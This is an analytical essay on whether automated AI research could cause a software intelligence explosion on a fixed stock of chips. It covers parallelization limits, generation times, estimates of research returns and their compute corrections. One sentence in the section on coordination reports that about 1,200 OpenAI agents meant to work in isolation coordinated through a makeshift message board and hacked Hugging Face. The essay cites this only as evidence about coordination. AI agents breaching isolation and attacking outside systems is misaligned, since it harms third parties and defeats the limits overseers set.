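Two papers from the summer of 2026 describe limits on research that buying more chips might not remove. One is how much research can go on in parallel, and the other is how long each round of improvement takes.

### How much work can happen at the same time

A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, because it can do everything twice. Phil Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research is different. A second copy of the same algorithm is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if someone can split the research into different useful tasks and recombine the results.

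The duplication parameter λ allows for some of this, but the basic research equation keeps λ constant however large the workforce becomes. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times faster, finishing a year's work in a little over two hours. Trammell finds this kind of extrapolation implausible. He gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test each improvement, probably over several rounds.

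He therefore adds another quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining research. A good simulator of the production line would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If P is the amount of research effort that these tools can put to use at one time, useful research input is the smaller of what the company has and what it can use:

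R = min(A × H, P)

Trammell thinks that P has usually grown fast enough that a lack of researchers was the tighter limit. Full automation could reverse this by supplying far more researchers than the thousands of people frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that one researcher's daily work takes about 500,000. That is enough for roughly 20 million automated researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's.

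When P is smaller than H, H drops out of the equation for software progress, and new chips add nothing to research input until P rises. The human tasks in Tadepalli's model have a similar effect, but full automation removes that limit, while the limit in Trammell's model remains.

### Three cases

While P limits research, the growth rate of software changes according to:

d(ln gA)/dt = λ × gP − β × gA

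The chip growth term from the earlier equation, λ × gH, drops out, and the outcome depends instead on how fast better software raises P. If P grows φ times as fast as software, the condition for an explosion becomes r × φ > 1. This has the same form as the Cobb-Douglas condition for experiments, r × γ > 1.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P keeps pace with research inputs, the standard model's result holds. If P grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If P grows only fast enough for exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without causing a lasting acceleration.

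The table applies these cases to the earlier example with r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5). It assumes that the company reaches the limit on the first day, so the rows with a limit are the same whether the stock of chips is fixed or triples every year.

| Rise in P when software doubles | gA at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, chips tripling yearly | 2.8 | 9.0 | – | – | infinite after 1.8 years |
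| 100% (φ = 1) | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 17.5 | infinite after 3.6 years |
| 87% (φ = 0.9) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | infinite after 8.9 years |
| 78% (φ = 0.83) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | stays at 2.8 |
| 41% (φ = 0.5) | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | falls towards zero |

A small shortfall in P's growth can delay or prevent the explosion. If each doubling of software raises P by 87% instead of 100%, the explosion takes more than twice as long, and at 78% it doesn't happen.

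Chip growth makes the first case harder to satisfy, because P has to keep up with the new chips as well as the better software. Suppose P rises in step with software and starts out ten times higher than the company needs. On a fixed stock of chips, the company would never reach the limit. If it triples its chips every year, it reaches the limit after 2.1 years. In the example, software reaches infinity after 1.8 years, so that limit would come too late to matter. But a limit that starts out only three times higher than needed would bind after one year, and from then on progress would accelerate only as it does on a fixed stock of chips.

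The limit matters more when r is below 1, because acceleration then depends on new chips. At r = 0.8, a chip stock that tripled every year raised gA from 2.8 to 3.8 over three years. If P limits research from the start and rises only in step with software, gA instead falls to 1.5, the same as with no new chips. So the strongest reason to think chip growth makes acceleration more likely holds only while a company can find useful work for its additional researchers.

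A company might still find other uses for the chips. Trammell notes that automation can speed up research without adding researchers, for example by making each one more intelligent, and a company with more chips can train smarter models. Developers could also make their AI systems think less alike, which wouldn't require a larger workforce either. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

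### Serial depth and coordination

Trammell shows that no company could come close to running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, however many chips it had. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. With today's storage technology, a device that held them all would be so big that light would need far longer than the universe's present age to cross it.

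Realistic research programmes try far fewer options, but many of their experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations have to wait for the results of others. In neural network training, for example, each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but shortening a single run beyond a certain point requires better technology, such as faster chips.

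Coordination is the other difficulty. A million AI researchers each need a different plan, and they have to learn from one another's results. Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, holds that the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, while 20 million automated researchers would form about 200 trillion.

Trammell points out that, unlike human researchers, new copies of an AI system can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects the switch from human to automated research to bring a large one-time jump in P, but the limit would still be finite. Raising it further is itself a research problem, with the same constraints as any other.

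Current systems offer a little evidence. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that develops many ideas, experiments and papers at once, and identifies the main problem this creates as orchestration, which means deciding which projects should advance, which need criticism and which should stop. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that about a thousand agents can work together without much preparation, but we can't tell from it how much the last few hundred contributed.

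Trammell proposes a test to measure how many AI agents can usefully work on a problem at once. Researchers would give increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train, and measure how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. They could then find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or make coordination harder, and measure how much that point shifts with better coordination tools.

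The test would have to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements, because a larger population gets further in a fixed period and so faces harder problems. Comparing how long each population takes to reach the same milestone would partly separate the two effects. NanoGPT also trains quickly, so the results would be better evidence about coordination than about the serial depth of frontier training runs.

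Until someone runs such tests, evidence about r can count against an explosion more easily than for one. In Trammell's model, if software has historically improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, automating research on a fixed stock of chips won't cause an explosion. If software has improved faster, whether an explosion occurs also depends on how quickly P can rise, which researchers have barely studied.

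### Improvement in generations

The basic research equation treats progress as continuous, so every tiny gain in software immediately helps produce the next, but real feedback takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares this feedback to the squeal of a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, a step can last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, by analogy with the spread of a disease.

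He then proves a theorem about when capability can reach infinity at a finite date. If Tn is the length of the nth generation, this singular growth happens if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sum T1 + T2 + T3 + … is finite.
- Capability, A, grows without bound as the number of generations increases.

Each generation adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after any finite number of generations. For A to pass every finite level before some date, the process must complete infinitely many generations by then, which is possible only if their lengths have a finite sum. A must also have no upper bound, since even infinitely many generations couldn't take it past one.

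A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total stays finite. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. But if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even though generation times shrink towards zero.

Whether a process has a singularity depends surprisingly little on how much each generation achieves. Ord considers a process whose generation times shrink as 1/n. It has no singularity, even though each generation multiplies A by 2^A. In another process, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and A reaches infinity in finite time even though the nth generation adds only 1/n to it.

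Growth without a singularity can still be super-exponential. Suppose each generation takes three months and successive generations multiply software efficiency by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Efficiency is then about 1,000 times higher after one year and about 70 billion times higher after two. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but efficiency is finite at every date.

In the basic research equation with a fixed stock of chips, all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity, meaning infinite capability in finite time. If each generation takes some minimum time, Ord considers super-exponential growth without a singularity the default. A minimum generation time therefore rules out an "intelligence explosion" as Cunningham and colleagues define it, which requires a singularity, but not the accelerating progress that Eth and Davidson mean by the term.

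### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years, and that AI systems take over the research behind this trend. When chips are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is:

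2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test a new chip. The first four doublings take as long as before, but every later one takes three months.

| Doubling | Speed of chips | Length without a floor | Finished after (years) | Length with a floor | Finished after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
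| 1st | 2× | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 4× | 1 year | 3 | 1 year | 3 |
| 3rd | 8× | 6 months | 3.5 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 4th | 16× | 3 months | 3.75 | 3 months | 3.75 |
| 5th | 32× | 6.5 weeks | 3.875 | 3 months | 4 |
| 10th | 1,024× | 34 hours | 3.996 | 3 months | 5.25 |
| 20th | 1 million× | 2 minutes | 4.000 | 3 months | 7.75 |

With the floor, progress accelerates for 3.75 years and then becomes exponential, with speed rising 16-fold every year. At year four, when the original series reaches infinity, chips are only 32 times faster than at the start. By year ten, they are over 500 million times faster, so progress can be fast even without a singularity.

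This result depends on each generation bringing the same proportional gain. Growth would become linear if each generation added a fixed amount, and would stay super-exponential if the proportional gain kept increasing. Ord finds the exponential version plausible. He expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens the generations, settle into a faster exponential, and then level off as AI approaches some limit on its capability.

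Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, since a rising growth rate alone isn't a sign of singular growth.

### What more chips do to generation time

Solomonoff's chips become faster. A company that buys more chips of the same speed gets a smaller benefit, because it can spread only part of each generation's work across them. The usual tool for calculating that benefit is Amdahl's law, which, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) explains, limits the gain from parallel work by the share that has to happen in sequence. Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to scientific research in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster, the total speed-up is:

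1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Making 40% of the work 90 times faster, for example, makes the whole job only 65% faster.

Suppose a company takes six months to develop a generation of AI. It can spread four and a half months of that work over more chips, but the other month and a half consists of steps that must be done one after another.

| Chips | Parallel part (months) | Serial part (months) | Generation time (months) | Speed-up |
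|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 1× |
| 3× | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2× |
| 9× | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3× |
| 27× | 0.17 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 3.6× |
| 81× | 0.06 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 3.9× |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4× |

If the company triples its chips every year, the first year of growth shortens each generation by three months, but the fourth shortens it by only about three days. Adding chips can never bring the generation time below a month and a half, so infinitely many generations would take infinitely long. Growth in the number of chips, however fast, therefore cannot satisfy Ord's first condition unless something else shortens the serial part.

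The company could instead keep the generation time the same and train a larger model. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law that describes using parallel machines to solve a bigger problem in the same time. New chips then increase what each generation achieves, and can still contribute to super-exponential growth.

If each generation of models took at least three months, at most four generations would fit in a year. Forethought equates ten years of progress with a ten-billion-fold rise in effective compute, so achieving that in one year would require each generation to multiply effective compute by about 316. Chips that tripled every year would supply a factor of only 1.3 per generation, and software would have to supply the rest. Three years of progress in one year would require a factor of 5.6 per generation. Improvements to a model between training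 runs would lower both requirements.

### Eth and Davidson on training time

Eth and Davidson consider training time one of the two main obstacles to an SIE, along with the shortage of compute for experiments. The most powerful models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, which takes months in large data centres. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to its role and takes much less time. If each generation of AI can design only a moderately better successor, and every successor takes months to train, progress could be much slower than the basic model implies.

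They reply in part that AI can improve without a new pretraining run. Developers can write better prompts, do more fine-tuning, or improve the scaffolding, meaning the software that connects a model to tools and other models. Ord doubts that this alone would produce large gains. Some of these improvement cycles take only seconds, but an unchanged model that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding would probably soon run out of improvements. Chan and colleagues also list repeated improvement of the same model as a way around long training runs, and say that nobody knows how much progress it can produce.

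Eth and Davidson argue that even if new training runs remain necessary, better algorithms could shorten them. Suppose that a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times more efficient. A developer could use a factor of three to shorten the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If this happened in every generation, the runs would last 60 days, 20 days, 6.7 days and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into 90 days. About a third of the efficiency gain, measured on a log scale, would go into speed instead of capability.

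Eth and Davidson add that training time could approach zero as long as each run is "somewhat faster than the last". Ord's theorem shows that this isn't enough for a singularity. Runs of 60, 30, 20, 15 days and so on (60/n) keep getting shorter, but their sum is infinite. A constant percentage cut would be enough, and even 10% per generation would fit infinitely many runs into 600 days. Such cuts can't continue forever, though. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson don't claim they can, and he expects training time to reach a minimum. Efficiency gains may also reduce the compute needed for each training step without reducing the number of steps, which would leave the serial part in place.

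In their reply, they also argue that developers choose how long a training run lasts, and growth in chips strengthens this part of the reply most. Developers weigh the value of finishing early against the price of computing power. If progress were so fast that a model would soon be obsolete, they would pay for shorter runs. Halving the length of a run takes about twice as many chips, so a company with a growing stock could do this more often, until it reached the serial limit.

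Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an SIE rather than prevent it. This is reasonable for an SIE as they define it, since progress can accelerate for a long time before generations reach their minimum length. They still call the question open, because repeatedly shortening training runs might lower returns too far for progress to keep accelerating. Eighteen months later, Chan and colleagues still had no direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow progress.

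## Whether past software progress depended on growing compute

Researchers estimate r from historical data, which covers a period when AI companies bought more chips every year, ran more experiments and trained larger models. Some of the progress attributed to research in these estimates may therefore have come from compute.

### How researchers estimate r

In the basic research equation, steady growth in research input eventually produces steady growth in software efficiency, at the rate r × gR. Rearranging this gives the usual estimate:

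r = gA / gR

If software efficiency triples every year while the research staff doubles, r is 1.10/0.69, or 1.6. The method assumes that both rates have been steady for some time. It also assumes that AI did little of the research during that period, so that human effort is a fair measure of research input.

Researchers estimate the numerator from how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen, and the denominator from counts of employees or published papers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses papers on language models and computer vision. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies computer chess, where program ratings provide an unusually good record of progress. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year by growth of 0.86 in the staff of leading AI companies, and collects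 the other published estimates for comparison.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Already reduced for fixed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1–4 | no (0.5–2 after their adjustment) |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | yes |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | no |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | no |
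| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | no |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | no |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and it comes from counting papers, which misses a lot of relevant research. For example, modern language models use residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out vision research.

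The value of r depends just as much on which workforce is counted. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. If the whole sector's work contributes to frontier software, r is 0.92/0.21, or 4.4. The periods also don't match, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

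### Experiments in the denominator

Tadepalli's 1.07 treats labour as the only input to past research. But the researchers also had far more compute for experiments each year. If labour has a weight of γ and experiment compute has the rest, research input grew at:

gR = γ × gL + (1 − γ) × gE

Here gL is the growth rate of labour and gE is the growth rate of experiment compute. For gE, Tadepalli cites Ho and Whitfill's figure that OpenAI's spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year, or 1.31 log points. The weights in the next table are assumptions. Half is a round number, and two-thirds is roughly the share of research spending that Ho and Whitfill attribute to compute.

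| Weight on experiment compute | Growth of research input | r | r × γ (must exceed 1 on fixed chips) | Yearly software gain needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 2.4× |
| one half | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 8.7× |
| two-thirds | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 32× |

Growth in experiment compute accounts for some of the past software progress, which lowers r from 1.07 to about 0.8. Experiment compute would also stop growing on a fixed stock of chips, so the Cobb-Douglas condition multiplies r by γ. Together, these corrections take the estimate from just above the threshold of 1 to less than half of it. Ho and Whitfill did a similar calculation with slightly faster software progress and also got a result well below 1.

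The correction is probably too small, because compute grew faster than spending as each dollar bought more of it. If price-performance improved 1.3-fold a year, which is the hardware gain Tadepalli cites for inference, then experiment compute grew 4.8-fold a year and r at equal weights is 0.76.

Davidson answered the experiment objection by arguing that better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, which brings the threshold back to r > 1. The historical estimate still falls below that threshold. If efficiency gains allow more experiments in the future, they also did so in the past, so past research input grew faster than the table assumes. With equal weights, it grew by 1.54 log points a year, and r is 0.60. Software would have to improve 8.7-fold a year to pass the test, the same rate as before.

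Compute growth still matters. With r at 0.85 and equal weights, the earlier formula for a growing stock gives long-run software growth of 1.6 log points a year, or fivefold, if AI does all the research and chips triple annually. Tadepalli's baseline is 2.5-fold a year. On fixed chips, software's growth rate would fall towards zero. So the evidence that makes an explosion on fixed chips less likely also makes chip growth more important to the pace of progress. If labour and experiments are complements, as one of the two specifications in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* suggests, no positive β allows an explosion on fixed chips.

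### Gains that grow with scale

Growth in *training* compute creates a different problem, because it may have inflated the numerator. The definition of effective compute treats better software as the same multiplier for small and large models, but some improvements help much more at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining old architectures with and without particular innovations. In one comparison, which Epoch AI reproduces in its 2026 review of software progress, they compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same prediction error in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

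Between those two points, training compute rose thirtyfold and the Transformer's advantage grew about fourfold, so each doubling of compute increased the advantage by about a third. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the same relationship held, a company that adopted the Transformer, stopped all research, and scaled its training runs at that rate would see its measured software efficiency almost double every year.

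A naive extrapolation to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. Tadepalli summarises the study's fuller accounting as a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.23-fold a year. Scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700 to this gain, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6 over the eleven years. Most of the gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla rebalancing.

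A factor of 2.6 in eleven years is 0.09 log points a year. Dividing that by Tadepalli's staff growth would put r at 0.10. This gives research too little credit, because inventing the Transformer was research even if its benefits needed scale, but crediting research with the whole gain would be too generous. Whether r is above 1 depends on how much a forecaster trusts the one study behind the scale-independent figure. Tadepalli's average gives that figure a weight of one-sixth, which puts r at 1.07. Leaving it out would raise r to 1.26, while giving it a weight of one-half would lower r to 0.68.

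The study has important limitations. Its experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 operations, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating by a factor of at least 100,000 in compute. The study also took its figure for data improvements from earlier literature and left out post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or reasoner.

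Exponential chip growth could produce acceleration if software research delivered a steady stream of scale-dependent innovations. With only one such innovation and steadily growing training runs, software's measured growth rate is higher but constant, so there is no acceleration, as the critics would predict. With a steady stream, each innovation would increase the gain from every later doubling of compute, so effective compute would grow faster and faster even though chips grew at a constant rate. If the stock of compute were fixed, each innovation would bring only a one-time gain. So far there have been only two large changes in more than a decade, which is too few to count as a steady stream.

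### Better data and cheaper inference

Epoch AI doubts that changes in architecture explain all software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later, have fairly similar architectures. If software improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is hard to attribute to architectural changes.

Much of the difference may come from better training data. Companies have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text and synthetic data generated by other models. Such progress might need fewer chips, and Epoch AI raises the possibility of a software-driven intelligence explosion that comes largely from better environments for reinforcement learning. Capabilities also improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale does.

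But improvements in data can also rely on compute that goes uncounted. DistilBERT, an early example of training a small model on a larger model's outputs, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A company that had to train BERT first would use 103% of BERT's training compute in total, so it would save nothing on training.

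A similar problem affects the inference estimate that gets half the weight in Tadepalli's average. That estimate is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After an adjustment for cheaper hardware, the compute needed fell 3.22-fold a year. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference compute takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Adjusting for hardware prices doesn't by itself remove this effect.

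OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released years earlier, yet it does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from comparisons like this that software improved two- to fivefold a year. So larger training runs can't explain all of the measured progress. But the comparison doesn't show how much compute OpenAI needed for the experiments behind the newer model.

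### Whether small experiments could have found the large advances

Discovering an innovation could take very little compute even if the innovation needs a great deal to be useful. Automated researchers might then find an advance as important as the Transformer on the chips they already had.

In 2025, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab surveyed the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek model families and divided their innovations into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. The team then tested several of the innovations on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, measuring how much extra compute a model without each one would need to predict text equally well.

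Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, describes the results in Epoch AI's newsletter. Layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention, which help at every scale, together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. The compute-dependent advances gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale, and Josephson estimates that they account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, brought no training benefit in the small test.

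The study is good evidence that the largest benefits appeared at scale, but weaker evidence that researchers needed scale to find the ideas. The team classified innovations partly by whether they turned up only in the largest models, which shows where developers used them rather than where researchers could have discovered them. Multi-query attention, for example, was introduced in 2019 with tests mainly on small models. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% figure depends largely on one invention.

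The LSTM comparison, however, suggests that discovering the Transformer's advantage did not require much compute. The advantage was already sixfold at 10^15 operations, a hundred-millionth of the compute at which the 20,000-fold figure applies. A laboratory with very few chips could have noticed this, and seeing the gap widen between two small scales would have hinted at how large it would become. But the experiment used a modern Transformer with years of refinements, so the original design may have looked less impressive.

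False positives may be the harder problem. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company with too few chips to test innovations at large scale can't tell which ones to use in its next model. Some methods also only help once models are large enough. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step, for example, would probably have been a waste of time.

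DeepSeek-V3 provides evidence for both sides. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, while Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Algorithms clearly made up for a shortage of chips, but Josephson notes that the most important of those algorithms work best at scale.

Davidson had argued that software progress didn't slow when the number of near-frontier experiments fell. Josephson replies that the experiments companies now call small use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than small experiments used a few years ago. They may be large enough to reveal scale-dependent gains even though they are tiny compared with a frontier run. If this is right, progress depends on the absolute size of experiments rather than their size relative to the largest model. Growth in the number of chips would then have helped past research considerably,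 even though frontier models grew faster.

### Corrections that raise r

At least one correction would raise the estimate of r. Several published values assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Epoch AI's review, which counts all training compute and includes progress in post-training, estimates that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The review concludes that this correction would raise r "several-fold".

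That is somewhat too strong. Because r is a ratio of growth rates in log points, moving from threefold to tenfold progress multiplies it by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. Doubling r would still matter a great deal. With Tadepalli's staff growth, tenfold progress gives an r of 2.7 when labour is the only input. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, r × γ is 1.06, just enough for an explosion on fixed chips. With two-thirds of the weight on experiment compute, it is 0.66, which is not enough.

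The tenfold figure is a best guess based on poor measurements. Estimates in the literature range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and most come from small sets of public models whose training compute researchers often have to guess. One common approach finds the model at each date that reaches some score with the least training compute, then fits a line. This can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 240-million-fold improvement over a year. Another approach fits a statistical model that assumes every company has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

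If software progress reached tenfold a year only recently, with the rise of reasoning models, it would be wrong to divide that rate by the growth of research input over the previous decade. A recent acceleration would also violate the method's assumption of steady growth.

After weighing the higher rate of progress against the role of scale, Epoch AI's reviewer thinks a software-driven intelligence explosion is less likely than they did before the review, but far from impossible. The reviewer estimates about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

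### Tadepalli's two conditions

A single r also hides Tadepalli's distinction between how cheaply AI performs research tasks and how many of them it can perform. An SIE in that model requires both to improve fast enough:

efficiency returns = gν / gR > 1

capability returns = gα / ((1 − σ) × gR) > 1

gν is the growth rate of efficiency on tasks that AI can already do, and gα is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only humans can do. The elasticity σ describes how easily one research task can replace another. The tasks that only humans can do limit what efficiency gains can achieve alone, and capability gains alone spread the same automated workforce over more tasks.

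The efficiency condition uses the 1.07 from the earlier table. For capability, no complete list of research tasks exists, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli estimates from the human completion times of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

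Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which would not be available in an SIE. Tadepalli therefore counts only the 46% of the growth that earlier work attributes to software. This portion reduces the human-only share by about 1.16 log points a year. At the baseline σ of 0.61, the condition requires a reduction of 0.34 log points a year, so the capability returns are 3.45.

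Unlike the efficiency test, the capability test explicitly corrects for growing compute. Without that correction, Tadepalli's estimate of the capability returns would have been about 7.5 instead of 3.45. The 3.45 figure is fragile because the estimate of how research work is spread across task lengths uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Using the 27 tasks longer than one hour instead would cut the capability returns to about 1.4.

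Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an SIE) | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

The 49% depends on the input ranges, which Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an SIE. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws is more robust. Uncertainty about efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether an SIE occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An SIE never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

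Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which affects the calibration only indirectly, through the upper end of the range for research input growth. That upper end, 1.15 log points, is Ho and Whitfill's figure with experiments included. The calibration therefore allows for experiments having contributed to past progress, but the model doesn't account for the fact that experiment compute stops growing once the chip stock is fixed.

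Adding that second correction would leave very few draws that produce an SIE. With equal weights and the baseline staff growth, efficiency would have to improve by 2.17 log points a year, and Tadepalli's range for it ends at 2.02. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate would exceed the required rate, but it describes the training compute needed to reach a capability, not the compute needed to run automated researchers on a fixed set of tasks.

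### Experiments that could separate the causes

More historical data of the same kind won't settle how much compute contributed, because staff, chips and software all grew together. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments in which researchers vary one of them at a time.

One proposal is to train models on old and new data with the same algorithm, to find out how much software progress comes from data. If a large share does, a software-driven intelligence explosion might be less likely, though AI systems could also improve data by filtering it or writing new problems. Another proposal is to test innovations across a wide range of model sizes. If researchers could reliably predict large-scale results from small runs, a shortage of chips would matter much less.

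The most direct test Ho and Whitfill propose would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. A rough calculation suggests that the test would need many teams. In the Cobb-Douglas model with λ at 0.6, halving a team's experiment compute would slow it by 19% if experiments have half the weight, and by 24% if they have two-thirds. These weights imply very different prospects for an SIE, but ordinary differences between teams could easily obscure a gap of five percentage points. Cutting compute to a tenth would make the results easier to tell apart, with slowdowns of 50% and 60%.

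Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would resolve everything. Testing whether an innovation works at the frontier takes frontier-scale compute, which only a handful of companies have.

### How strong the feedback is now

AI systems already do part of the research, so the strength of the loop can in principle be measured directly. Cunningham and colleagues divide the effect of better algorithms on further improvements into two parts, and their condition for acceleration depends on the sum. The first part is the direct effect, which includes the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The second comes from what they call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research. The strength of this second part is the product of the strengths of those two links.

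One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It finds that progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, it estimates that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise in the index makes research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase needed.

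The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as it would need to be, though they find that it has been getting stronger. Another of their reasons for doubt is that past algorithmic progress depended on compute scaling. In a note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming.

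An acceleration might also be narrower than the index implies. AI systems could become much better at optimising the benchmarks that AI companies use in research, but improve little at the broader tasks that matter to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI might excel at some types of algorithmic improvement but not others, which would eventually create a bottleneck in the feedback loop.

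The companies' own figures have risen faster than any of these estimates. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A later Anthropic study by Favaro and Wright (2026) divides the company's model research into 378 task categories, weights them by staff time, and rates how far Claude has automated each one. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

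These numbers measure the share of the work that AI does, which is closer to Tadepalli's capability condition than to the efficiency condition, which is more likely to fail. Anthropic was also adding chips quickly during this period, so we can't tell from them how much of the change would have happened without new compute. Tadepalli could not use the later study in the calibration because Anthropic published only totals, not the list of tasks or their individual ratings.

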